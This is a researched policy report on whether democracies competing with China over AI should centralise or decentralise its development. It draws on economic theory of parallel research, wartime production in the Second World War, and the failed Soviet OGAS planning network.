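# Decentralised and centralised AI strategy when rival states do not share liberal democratic values

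## What centralised and decentralised mean, and why rivalry raises the question

In centralised development of artificial intelligence (AI), one authority decides which projects get resources and who may use the results. In decentralised development, many independent actors, such as firms, universities and individual programmers, decide for themselves what to build, release and use. Every large country mixes the two. The mix is usually a matter of economic policy, but it becomes a matter of security when a democracy competes over AI with a state that rejects its political values. Most of the current debate is about the United States and China.

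A democracy in that position fears losing to a state that can command its whole industry, but it also fears coming to resemble that state in the effort to win. The second fear is much older than AI. *The Long Telegram* (Kennan, 1946), a dispatch from the American embassy in Moscow that shaped Cold War policy, ended by warning that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping". Keeping to American methods seemed to carry little risk, because Kennan judged the Soviet Union to be far weaker than the Western world as a whole and counted every improvement in American society as a victory over Moscow.

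With AI the disadvantage looks greater. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI, sees no country more likely to overtake it, and concludes that democracies have to arm themselves with AI. (Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that supplies American defence and intelligence agencies, so the conclusion suits its business.) He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a harder case, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. Amodei's main worry about them is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, which would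 centralise power inside the democracy itself.

### Four meanings of "centralised"

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough machines can run the model and alter it. Compute is the processing power needed to train and use models, supplied mainly by specialised chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

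People who call a country's AI centralised may be referring to how many projects build frontier models, who controls those projects, who may use or modify the models, or who owns the compute. The United States has several rival companies building frontier models, but a few companies own most of the compute. A government with a single national laboratory could publish the weights of its model, which would let any number of people use it independently.

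Command also differs from ownership. A government can steer private firms through plans, funding, procurement and permissions, as China's does in a system that also has a good deal of commercial competition. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities), Forethought expects fewer projects to mean closer ties to government and less outside access to their models. A lone project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, and it would probably be closer to the American government because the president's limited attention would not be split among several projects. A lone project could still let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But that access would depend on policy, which Forethought points out is easier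 to reverse than a competitive market.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, depend almost entirely on the five large owners. So a developer may be quite free to choose what it builds and still depend on a company that could cut off its compute. A government that wanted to take control of the industry would also have to deal with rather few companies.

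### Finding new methods and scaling known ones

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks that whether a state gets better technology by centralising depends on how developed the technology already is. In *How Progress Ends* (Frey, 2025), he argues from a thousand years of economic history that decentralisation helps societies explore new technologies, while bureaucracy helps them scale the ones they have.

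Frey argues that a country that is catching up knows what it wants to build because someone else has built it, so officials can set targets, compare factories and coordinate suppliers. At the frontier, nobody knows the right target, and the useful knowledge is scattered among the people trying things out, which was Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning. Japan is Frey's most telling example, since it was neither poor nor communist. Close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers made Japanese car workers 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. Then the centre of innovation moved from hardware to software, where the same tight networks kept newcomers out. In the United States, antitrust pressure had made IBM sell its software separately from its machines, which left room for firms such as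 Microsoft. French planners' targets similarly worked while technology changed predictably and failed when it did not.

Frey told Science|Business, a European news service on research policy, that societies have to switch between centralised and dispersed arrangements as they approach or fall behind the frontier, and that institutions suited to one phase tend to outlive it.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, warns about both China and the United States. In China, he writes, licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable conglomerates, and provincial officials who once experimented now chase patent counts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up, did innovative work without strong political connections, but it has no robust legal protection if the party's priorities change. In the United States, the trouble comes from incumbents, which use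 non-compete clauses to stop engineers from leaving to found rival firms, lobby for rules that favour them, and buy stakes in promising start-ups. By Frey's figures for 2025, Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialised processors used for training language models, and Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI held about 70 percent of the commercial market for those models.

Frey's main objection in China is to who commands the firms. In the United States it is to how few firms there are and what they own. Antitrust law might help with the American problem, but it would not help a Chinese founder who has lost favour with the government.

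Part of Frey's evidence about AI is also out of date. Frey argued that scale alone would not bring breakthroughs, citing large language models' scores of about 5 percent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Newer models have since scored far higher on tests of this kind. This does not refute the thesis, because the scores alone do not show how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from new methods. But the thesis now depends more on the history of other technologies.

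### Routes and owners

The advantage of dispersal at the frontier has a simple arithmetic behind it, which an invented example can bring out. Suppose that a society has 12 units of money to spend on finding a new method. Each possible route costs k units to try, so the budget pays for 12/k routes. Each route works with probability 0.2, and the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. All of them fail with probability 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each route, so the chance of at least one success is

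1 − 0.8^(12/k).

If a route takes 2 units, the society can try six and has about a 74 percent chance of success. If each takes 4 units, it can try three, and the chance falls to 49 percent. If a single route takes all 12 units, the chance is 20 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but Scherer (2011) uses the same form of calculation (one minus the probability that everything fails) in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* to work out how many research projects a funder should run side by side.

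Much depends on k. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force's research adviser RAND, found that the case for parallel routes is clearest when the hoped-for advance is large, the best route is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. If small training runs show which ideas will work in a large model, AI meets all three conditions, and a country can explore widely before it spends heavily. If only a full-sized run can show this, k approaches the whole budget, and dividing the money among competing projects may leave none of them able to finish, which is a real argument for centralisation.

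Rivalry matters because it makes delay more harmful. Scherer revisits Nelson's example of a fighter aircraft, in which each prototype costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a design that is quick and cheap to complete. With one prototype, the project is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. Building two at once lowers this to $88 million and about 51 months. Building up to three in turn, and stopping at the first good one, is cheapest at about $80 million but takes nearly 66 months. A country with no competitor might well choose to wait, but one that expects a rival to get there first has reason to pay for several approaches at the same time.

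However, the formula depends on the number of independent routes, not on who owns them. A single ministry that funds six independent routes has the same 74 percent chance as six companies with one route each. Scherer likewise says that a firm, a government agency or a whole market can pursue parallel paths, and the American atomic bomb programme at first backed five ways of producing fissionable material. The argument from parallel routes to dispersed ownership therefore needs a further premise, that a single authority closes routes too early or never opens them.

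Some theory supports that premise. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assume that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and compare hierarchies with dispersed systems, in which several people can approve a project independently. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and dispersed systems accept more bad ones. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the arithmetic for two reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. If either can approve it alone, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p); if both must approve, the probability is p². If each reviewer approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, the dispersed system accepts 91 percent of the good and 51 percent of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 49 percent of the good and 9 percent of the bad.

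Sah and Stiglitz consider the conditions that favour dispersal more plausible. They are judging by expected profit, however, and assume that a bad project loses little beyond its backers' money. A bad AI project could harm people who had no part in it. If that harm is large enough, a system that lets through half of the bad projects does more harm than good, even if it also lets through nearly all of the good ones. The same two formulas can therefore support either side, depending on how much harm one expects a bad project to do.

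Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, describe a central funder that has trouble stopping a project once it has spent money on it, because finishing the project can look better than writing it off. To protect itself, the funder screens projects severely before they start, using what it already knows, and so rejects promising ideas along with hopeless ones. It ends up with fewer parallel projects and a lower chance of success.

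The damage from centralisation varies by industry. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, find it greatest where prior knowledge is poor and the research stage is cheap, which they think explains why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear or aerospace technology. Frontier AI resembles both groups. Its researchers often cannot tell in advance which idea will work, as in early computing, but its largest training runs need capital on the scale of aerospace. The theory therefore does not give a single answer for AI, but it suggests central control would harm the search for ideas more than the building of data centres.

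A centralised rival can still be a threat. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) compares a society's decision-makers to investment managers who divide its wealth among them. With fewer managers, the average return can stay the same, but results vary more because each manager's talent or folly has a larger effect. Coordination may also raise the average, and one very bad ruler may do damage that lasts for decades. If a brief lead in AI could be decisive, even a rival that usually chooses badly is dangerous, because a single good decision could give it that lead.

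The example also assumed that the routes were independent, and in practice they seldom are. Researchers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy the same chips. If all six routes depend on one shared assumption, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance of success is 20 percent, however many companies are at work. If there is an even chance that the six routes are linked in this way and an even chance that they are independent, the probability of at least one success is about 47 percent, slightly lower than with three independent routes.

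Competition can make rivals' projects more alike. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) show that rival firms choose projects that are too similar, because society gains only from the best result, whoever achieves it, while each firm wants to be the winner. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) likewise find that competitive markets put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns. Merging the firms does not solve the problem in Letina's (2016) analysis, *The road not taken*, where a merger reduces both duplication and variety, and stronger competition increases variety. Central funding can also produce similar projects, since, as Scherer observes, an organisation that runs several projects may favour one broad approach in all of them. The number of companies or laboratories in a country is therefore weak evidence of how many different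 approaches it is trying.

### Which values, and whose

In this report, "liberal democratic values" means rights that people hold against the state, power that opponents can contest through elections and courts, and freedom of expression. The phrase can be stretched to cover almost anything Western governments favour, but this narrow sense is enough to state the dilemma. A government could centralise the ownership of compute without weakening any of these values, or leave every AI company in private hands and use their products to watch its citizens.

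Critics doubt that the world divides into two camps along this line. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, pointed to rankings in which Singapore, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Israel followed the two leaders, and noted that most of the top ten countries were open democracies with interests of their own. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, trained its Falcon model on Amazon's cloud and then released it openly. Fewer countries compete at the frontier. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe, and calls the AI world bipolar for now. But it also treats the leading laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors, which makes it harder to describe the rivalry as a contest between two governments.

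The idea of a race has critics. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first to build artificial general intelligence would win a permanent advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the talk of a race to technology executives, and quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen names Chinese dominance as AI's greatest risk. People with an interest in the matter may still be right about China, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share it.

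The democracies' own record is also open to question. Frey told Science|Business that the Trump administration's system of tariff exemptions invites cronyism, so that American firms now need managers with political skill more than technical skill. He makes much the same charge about China. Amodei writes that safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on the population are already eroding in some democracies, and that AI could get round the remaining ones because it needs so few people to operate it. He thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could now transcribe them all and use them to work out most citizens' loyalties.

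## War production, 1939–1945

The best-known argument for trusting free economies in a contest with dictatorships is that they out-produced them in the Second World War. The United States became the "arsenal of democracy" and made far more weapons than its enemies. However, the war tested scaling more than discovery, since most of the effort went into mass-producing things that engineers already knew how to build. Frey thinks bureaucracy is well suited to that task, and no major power in the war left it to the market.

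### How the United States mobilised

In 1938 Allied purchases of American aircraft were five times as large as the American government's, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank. The Allies also offered to pay for new engine factories. American government money came later, after the German victories of 1940. In June of that year the army adopted a $6 billion programme to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build factories that could supply four million.

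The government chose to build new plants before it had fully used the old ones. As Hacker points out, this was also a choice of military strategy, because it meant American forces could not fight at full strength until late 1943. By the end of 1940, work had begun on 22 munitions plants. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the War Department had finished 57 percent of its new construction.

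The government owned more than 60 of the army's new munitions factories, but private companies ran them. Most of these companies had never made munitions. Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble filled bombs and shells, because the army valued good management over experience with explosives. Officials decided what they wanted and how much. The firms found the managers and workers, organised production and often simplified the designs.

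The US government took longer to organise itself. President Roosevelt revived an advisory commission in May 1940, replaced it with the Office of Production Management in January 1941, and replaced that with the War Production Board in January 1942. A month later the administration stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed the country's largest industry for war work. Even so, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) describes the surge in output during the first year of the war as almost entirely unregulated. Agencies with overlapping powers competed for the same factories, and by mid-1942 they had issued contracts worth more than everything the country produced in 1941.

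There was not enough metal to fill all the wartime orders. Officials had been giving each order a priority rating made up of letters and numbers, and a supplier with too many orders had to fill the highest-rated ones first. But if the top-rated orders alone called for 130 tonnes of copper and the mills had only 100, some urgent weapons would go unfinished.

Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, describe two attempts to fix this. In the first half of 1942 the government introduced a Production Requirements Plan to collect the information it lacked about firms and their needs, but the plan soon showed serious defects. In November the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which compared the requirements of the war programmes with the available supply and then divided that supply among users. It took effect in 1943,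 at first only for copper, aluminium and special steels, and had resolved most of the shortages by the end of that year.

Officials also kept using prices. Copper producers received a premium of 17 cents a pound, but only on copper mined above a quota. Losman and colleagues put the cost in 1943 at almost $25 million and estimate that a higher price for all copper would have cost more than five times as much.

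US Army planners had expected mobilisation to take eighteen months, but deliveries of most munitions peaked in late 1943 and 1944, more than three years after the programme of June 1940. The United States could tolerate the delay because oceans protected its factories and other countries' armies were already holding the front. By then it had built a system of state direction in which the government set the goals, financed much of the plant and rationed the scarcest inputs, while firms kept a good deal of freedom over methods.

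### Output and income

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the great powers' weapons output, GDP and military spending. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the War Production Board, estimated the munitions values below, and Harrison reprinted them in 1988. They are totals for three years at 1944 American prices.

| | GDP per head, 1938 (1990 dollars) | Munitions, 1942–44 ($ billion) | Combat aircraft, 1942–44 | Tanks and self-propelled guns, 1942–44 | Military share of national income, 1940 / 1942 / 1943 |
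|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,134 | 100 | 153,100 | 86,000 | 2% / 31% / 42% |
| Britain | 5,983 | 31 | 61,600 | 20,700 | 44% / 52% / 55% |
| Soviet Union | 2,150 | 41.5 | 84,800 | 77,500 | 17% / 61% / 61% |
| Germany | 5,126 | 39 | 65,000 | 35,200 | 40% / 64% / 70% |
| Japan | 2,356 | 13.5 | 40,700 | 2,400 | 22% / 33% / 43% |

(The Soviet shares are at constant prices and the others at current prices.)

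The United States and Britain together produced about 2.5 times the munitions of Germany and Japan. Over the same three years, by Harrison's figures, their combined GDP was about 2.7 times that of Germany, Austria and Japan. Their lead in munitions was therefore no greater than their lead in GDP, and the totals do not suggest that free economies were better at turning income into arms.

The ranking of countries by munitions output per unit of GDP has little to do with their politics. The Soviet Union made roughly 80 percent more munitions per unit of GDP than the United States. Britain and Germany each made about a fifth more, and Japan slightly less. These ratios reflect effort as well as efficiency. The United States started late, its household consumption kept rising each year, and it was the only major Ally that never had to direct industrial workers to their jobs.

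The dictatorships devoted larger shares of their income to the war, but Allied aid makes the gap look larger than it was. Britain and the Soviet Union fought partly with American goods, which are counted in their military spending although American taxpayers and lenders paid for them. For 1943, Harrison puts military spending at 76 percent of net national income in both Germany and the Soviet Union. He puts the share each country financed from its own output at 60 percent for Germany, 58 for the Soviet Union, 53 for the United States and 47 for Britain. Japan's share stayed at a third or less until 1942, then rose to 76 percent in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

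### Wealth and the Soviet exception

Harrison (2004) argues in *Why the Rich Won* that some countries mobilised better than others mainly because they were richer beforehand. Across twenty cases from the two world wars, pre-war GDP per head, with an allowance for which war it was, explains about three-fifths of the variation in how far output rose or fell. In a second comparison, of fourteen cases, income, distance from the fighting and the type of economic system explain more than four-fifths of the variation in how quickly governments moved resources into war spending. According to the fitted equation, a country with twice the income per head would shift about 19 percentage points more of its GDP to the war in its first full year.

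The samples are small, and the results depend on which other variables the equation includes. Once Harrison adds distance from the front, income no longer has a clear effect on output. Remote belligerents such as Canada and Australia were also rich, so the data cannot separate the two influences. The effect of income on war spending appears only when the equation treats the Soviet Union as a special case.

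A plausible mechanism starts with food. In a poor country, most people farmed largely for themselves and sold the surplus to buy cloth and tools. When industry turned to weapons, there was little left for them to buy, so they kept their grain and the towns went hungry. Governments then tried to buy food at low fixed prices, which made farmers even less willing to sell. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more instead. Russia's economy collapsed in the First World War through this cycle of shortages and withheld grain.

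The Soviet economy survived 1942, though by this reasoning it should have collapsed. Soviet income per head before the war was about two-fifths of Germany's, and invasion cut Soviet GDP by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Yet in those two years the government moved 44 percent of national product from civilian to military use, the largest such shift that Harrison records for any great power. From 1942 to 1944 Soviet factories built more than twice as many tanks as Germany's and 30 percent more aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictatorships, or planned economies, are bad at war production.

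The Soviet lead over Germany was narrower in value than in numbers. Goldsmith's estimates put Soviet munitions at $11.5 billion against Germany's $8.5 billion in 1942, $14 billion against $13.5 billion in 1943, and $16 billion against $17 billion in 1944. Foreign aid also helped the Soviet Union, providing up to a quarter of its aircraft and a fifth of its tanks at their respective peaks, and American trucks and tinned food later let the Red Army keep pursuing the retreating Germans. But foreign supplies were still minor in 1942, when, by Harrison's estimate, the Soviet Union committed as much as two-thirds of its national income to the war from its own resources.

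Among the contributions of Soviet central command, Harrison stresses control of food. Stalin had forced the peasants into collective farms, so in wartime the state could feed soldiers and war workers first and leave the peasants whatever remained. Harrison considers collective farming a disaster for peacetime development, and a democracy could hardly copy it. The Soviet Union had also placed defence orders throughout civilian industry before the war, so those factories could convert quickly when the invasion came.

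Detailed planning contributed much less to the Soviet war effort, at least at first. In 1941 Stalin put individual members of the war cabinet in charge of tanks, aircraft and armaments, with dictatorial powers, and local people moved much of the threatened industry without waiting for permission from Moscow. Weapons output multiplied while everything that supported it (steel, coal, electricity, transport) fell into what Harrison calls an "utter shambles". The government restored a working balance only towards the end of 1942, after about eighteen months. Japan, by contrast, centralised its economy heavily, mobilised late and collapsed. Harrison's 1998 survey concludes that the ability to hold an economy together under intense stress mattered more than detailed controls.

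The statistics cannot show how much credit central command deserves. Harrison's equation has a term for command economies, which adds about 31 percentage points to the predicted shift into war spending. But the term applies only to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, so it measures how far that one country departed from the pattern. It would be the same whether the cause was planning, terror, early preparation or size.

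### German aircraft factories before Speer

According to legend, one able minister, Albert Speer, rescued Germany's disorganised war economy. Speer took over the armaments ministry in February 1942, and by July 1944 the official index of weapons output had more than tripled. Historians have credited him with cutting the number of weapon types, making firms share what they knew, and replacing cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. Cost-plus contracts paid a firm its costs plus a percentage, so a firm that became more efficient earned less.

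Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, checked this account against the annual audits of seven firms. These firms were about half of Germany's aircraft producers, and aircraft accounted for about 40 percent of its armaments. The audits show that the important reforms came before the war. The air ministry switched to fixed prices in spring 1937. It set the price of a batch of aircraft in advance and let the firm keep savings up to a limit, then used the firm's new costs to set a lower price for later batches. In 1938 the ministry decided to concentrate production on a few types.

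Long production runs gave the firms time to learn. Most of the seven worked on the Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber. In October 1939 each aircraft took about 100,000 hours of labour. By August 1941 the average at three of the firms had fallen to 15,317 hours, and by 1943 Junkers, the largest, needed about 7,000. Across the seven firms, value added per manual worker grew by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940 and by 6 percent in 1941. In 1942 and 1943, under Speer, it grew by less than 4 percent a year.

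Output kept rising in those years largely because the factories had more machines and more workers, many of them forced labourers. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of manual workers by March 1944. The index also overstated Speer's results. His administration deliberately chose two months of low production in early 1942 as the baseline, and it counted repaired equipment and weapons made in occupied countries.

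Junkers learned in this way despite losing between a fifth and a third of its workforce every year. Budraß and colleagues conclude that mainly the managers learned, by improving assembly lines and methods that newcomers could follow. Sudden orders from above could undo their work. Heinkel's plant had to switch from one bomber to wings for the Ju 88 and then to a different bomber, and its output per worker fell. In 1943 the ministry told Henschel to prepare for a new heavy fighter, then changed its mind when the conversion was almost complete.

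A later version of the study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), adds that more outsourcing was another main source of productivity growth. Both versions cover only aircraft. Speer may have made more difference in other industries, since Harrison dates Germany's general move from craft methods to mass production to 1942 and 1943. For aircraft, though, the evidence is strong, and it weakens any simple contrast between free enterprise and dictatorship. The Nazi air ministry used profit to make firms more efficient, even those the state partly owned, years before Speer supposedly rescued the war economy.

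### Do democracies win wars?

Researchers have also studied whether democracies tend to win wars regardless of how much they produce. In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) examined wars between states since 1816. By their count, democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and dictatorships won 60 percent. When attacked, democracies won 63 percent of the time and dictatorships 34 percent. Reiter and Stam suggest that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win because they fear losing office after a defeat. They also argue that soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative and have better leaders. They do not find that democracies win through economic strength, so their findings, even if correct, do not support the claim about production.

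The Second World War fits only part of this explanation. German and Japanese leaders did choose their wars badly. They gambled on quick victories and often left economics out of their calculations, as Harrison notes. But Harrison also observes that British and American troops often lost to Axis forces of equal numbers and equipment, which one would not expect if democracies had better soldiers.

Desch (2002) objects in *Democracy and Victory* that many of the wars in the data are not fair tests. In some, the democracy was far stronger than its opponent or had much more at stake. In others, including both world wars, democracies fought alongside autocracies, and it makes little sense to credit democracy with a victory that the Red Army did so much to win. Desch excludes these wars and finds that regime type hardly matters in the rest. Reiter and Stam replied that it is better to control for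 power statistically than to discard cases. This is reasonable where one side was merely stronger, but less convincing for mixed alliances, where it is hard to decide whose victory it was.

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data, which left out wars that ended in a draw and classed countries that joined a war already under way as either initiators or targets. When Downes included draws and put late joiners in their own category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Downes also describes how President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 for domestic political reasons, despite doubts about victory. Democracies have started so few wars that a handful of coding decisions can determine whether the result appears, and it would be unwise to base a strategy for AI on that result.

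### From munitions to AI

The wartime lesson that applies best to AI is the value of building capacity beforehand. The United States already had car factories to convert, and its new munitions plants were ready because construction had begun eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. Chip factories, power stations and data centres also take a long time to build, so no government can produce them quickly once a crisis has begun. The lesson is less comfortable for Americans than it used to be because, Hacker writes, China is now the superior manufacturer by many measures.

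The United States supplied machinery and weapons, while the Soviet Union and Britain supplied bases and did most of the fighting. Harrison describes the result as an economically integrated whole. Each Axis power, by contrast, relied on its own isolated empire. Advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries, so a democracy that tried to win alone would give up an advantage that the wartime Allies had.

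The Controlled Materials Plan may be the most useful precedent because it fell between central planning and a free market. The government rationed a few metals that every weapon needed but did not try to plan each factory's work. A government that wanted to steer AI in an emergency could similarly ration compute and electricity while leaving laboratories free to choose their methods. It would need to know who had the chips and what they were doing with them. American officials lacked such knowledge about industry in 1941, but it should be easier to gather when a few companies own most of the compute.

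Bulk production of a known product carries over to AI much less well. An air ministry in 1941 knew what a bomber was and could count its bombers, but each one took thousands of hours to build. A trained AI model costs almost nothing to copy, and the hard part is finding out how to make a better one. Quantity still matters when millions of copies have to run at once, because that takes many chips. But the Allies' strategy was to beat better-made weapons with larger numbers of weapons, and nobody knows whether many weaker models could make up for a rival's stronger one.

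The Allies also had time to use their economic strength, which decided the war only after the Axis had failed to win quickly. If a rival gained a decisive lead in AI within months, a larger economy might have no time to catch up. Harrison warns against applying the findings outside the years from 1914 to 1945. In Harrison's view, nuclear weapons made economic weight less important because any rich country, however small, or any large one, however poor, could buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. If powerful AI turns out to be as cheap, superior industry will protect the democracies much less than it did in 1944.

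## Soviet central planning and its unbuilt computer network

The Soviet Union's planned economy built more tanks and aircraft than Germany's during the Second World War. In peacetime it had to supply a whole country with goods of every kind, and by the late 1950s some Soviet scientists believed that only computers could keep it manageable. Their attempt to computerise planning is relevant to AI because some writers now argue that better machines could remove the old weakness of central control.

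### Hayek's objection and Lange's answer

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has the complete knowledge of a society's resources, wants and techniques that would make deciding what to produce a matter of logic. Much of this knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey it to a central board because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

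Hayek used tin to illustrate how a market adjusts to change. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises, and users of tin economise without needing to know which of the two has happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so the adjustment spreads through the whole economy although hardly anyone knows what caused it. Hayek did not think these adjustments were perfect. He also allowed that a board of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts.

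The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a socialist state could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. He was replying to the claim that planners could never solve the thousands of simultaneous equations involved. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second. He now saw the market as a pre-electronic computing device that was slow and prone to cycles.

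Lange did not want to abolish markets, because some problems would be too large for any computer and planners would have to check their forecasts against what consumers bought. But he thought computers could plan long-term investment, which markets had never done. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. For example, people wanted television sets only after there was a television industry.

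Lange's answer deals with how long the calculation takes, but not with Hayek's question of where the numbers in the equations come from. For example, the manager of a nail factory that can make 120 tonnes a year might tell the ministry that it can make 100. The ministry then sets a target of 100 tonnes, with a bonus for reaching it. If the factory made 120, the ministry would ask for 120 the next year, and one broken machine would then cost the manager the bonus, so the factory makes 102. Because the target is in tonnes, it also makes mostly large nails, although builders are short of small ones. A computer that receives these figures can solve every equation correctly and still produce a bad plan, however fast it is.

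Soviet managers were preoccupied with production quotas, often at the expense of quality, which the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) lists among the reasons the country lagged in computing. Economists could not easily correct official figures. According to Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, they could cite only published or officially approved statistics, however distorted.

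### The plan for OGAS

Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed a national network for economic planning in 1959. The armed forces feared that they would have to share information with civilian planners, and the proposal failed. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, put forward a larger scheme that became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.)

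OGAS would have linked one computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices through the existing telephone system. Factories would send figures to planners, who would use computer models to anticipate shortages and adjust the plan. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments. He calculated that if planners kept working on paper, their bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

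The network's design was less centralised than its purpose suggests. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that the network resembled a pyramid commanded from Moscow, but that any two authorised points could also communicate directly.

American officials took the idea very seriously, though the network was still only a proposal. Gerovitch (2008) quotes an October 1962 memo in which one of President Kennedy's senior aides warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat.

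Glushkov went to the Kremlin on 1 October 1970 to ask the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, to fund the network, as Peters recounts in *The Soviet InterNyet*. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised support, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither came to the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, which would have come under the Central Statistical Administration and which he saw as a threat to his own ministry. The Politburo refused to fund the full network.

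The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor, dates official approval of the OGAS concept to the party congress of 1971. But the government funded separate systems in ministries and factories instead of the network. Spending on computerised management rose from 1 billion roubles in 1966–70 to a projected 11 billion in 1981–85. Official statistics showed 3,672 management systems in about 44,000 industrial enterprises by the end of 1985, and most of the systems did little more than accounting.

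Computers that controlled physical processes, such as production lines, spread faster than management systems. Soviet industry introduced about 520 process-control systems a year in the early 1980s, against 180 management systems. One reason, perhaps among several, is that a management system might reveal to the ministry how much a factory could produce, while a computer regulating a furnace would not. According to the CIA study, management systems threatened managers' ability to control and manipulate information.

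### Why the network failed

Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that Soviet institutions defeated the project by competing with one another. He contrasts it with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the US Department of Defense launched in 1969. ARPANET had steady government funding and researchers who worked together, while Soviet ministries fought over budgets and control.

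A review in Technology and Society, published by the engineers' association IEEE, objects to the phrase because it treats conflicts of interest as unique to capitalism. The comparison is also uneven, because ARPANET linked research computers and did not threaten any government department, whereas OGAS would have exposed the accounts of the whole economy. American departments might well have resisted a network like OGAS too.

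Technological backwardness clearly played some part in the failure to build the network, although Peters rejects it as the explanation. When officials first studied a state network of computer centres, between 1964 and 1966, the necessary hardware was not available. Twenty years later the CIA study still found slow, unreliable computers, poor telephone lines and too little training. More money in 1970 would have eased some of these problems, but it would not have given managers a reason to enter honest figures.

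The episode also suggests that the Soviet Union was less centralised than it is often portrayed. Peters described it to Gershon as a collection of fiefdoms, which resisted reform because they were free to pursue their own interests. Having many decision-makers brought the country few of the benefits that Hayek expected from dispersal, because a Soviet ministry could block a useful system without the risk a company faces of losing customers to a competitor that adopts it.

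### Copying American chips

The Soviet Union made its first chip only four years after the United States, and built Zelenograd, a new city outside Moscow, to design chips for the military. But *Why Russia Lacks ‘Smart’ Weapons* (Miller, 2022) describes how an exchange student, Boris Malin, returned from Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip in his luggage. The official in charge of microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one, without any deviations". Soviet factories later used chipmaking tools calibrated in inches, although the country used the metric system, because this made American designs easier to reproduce.

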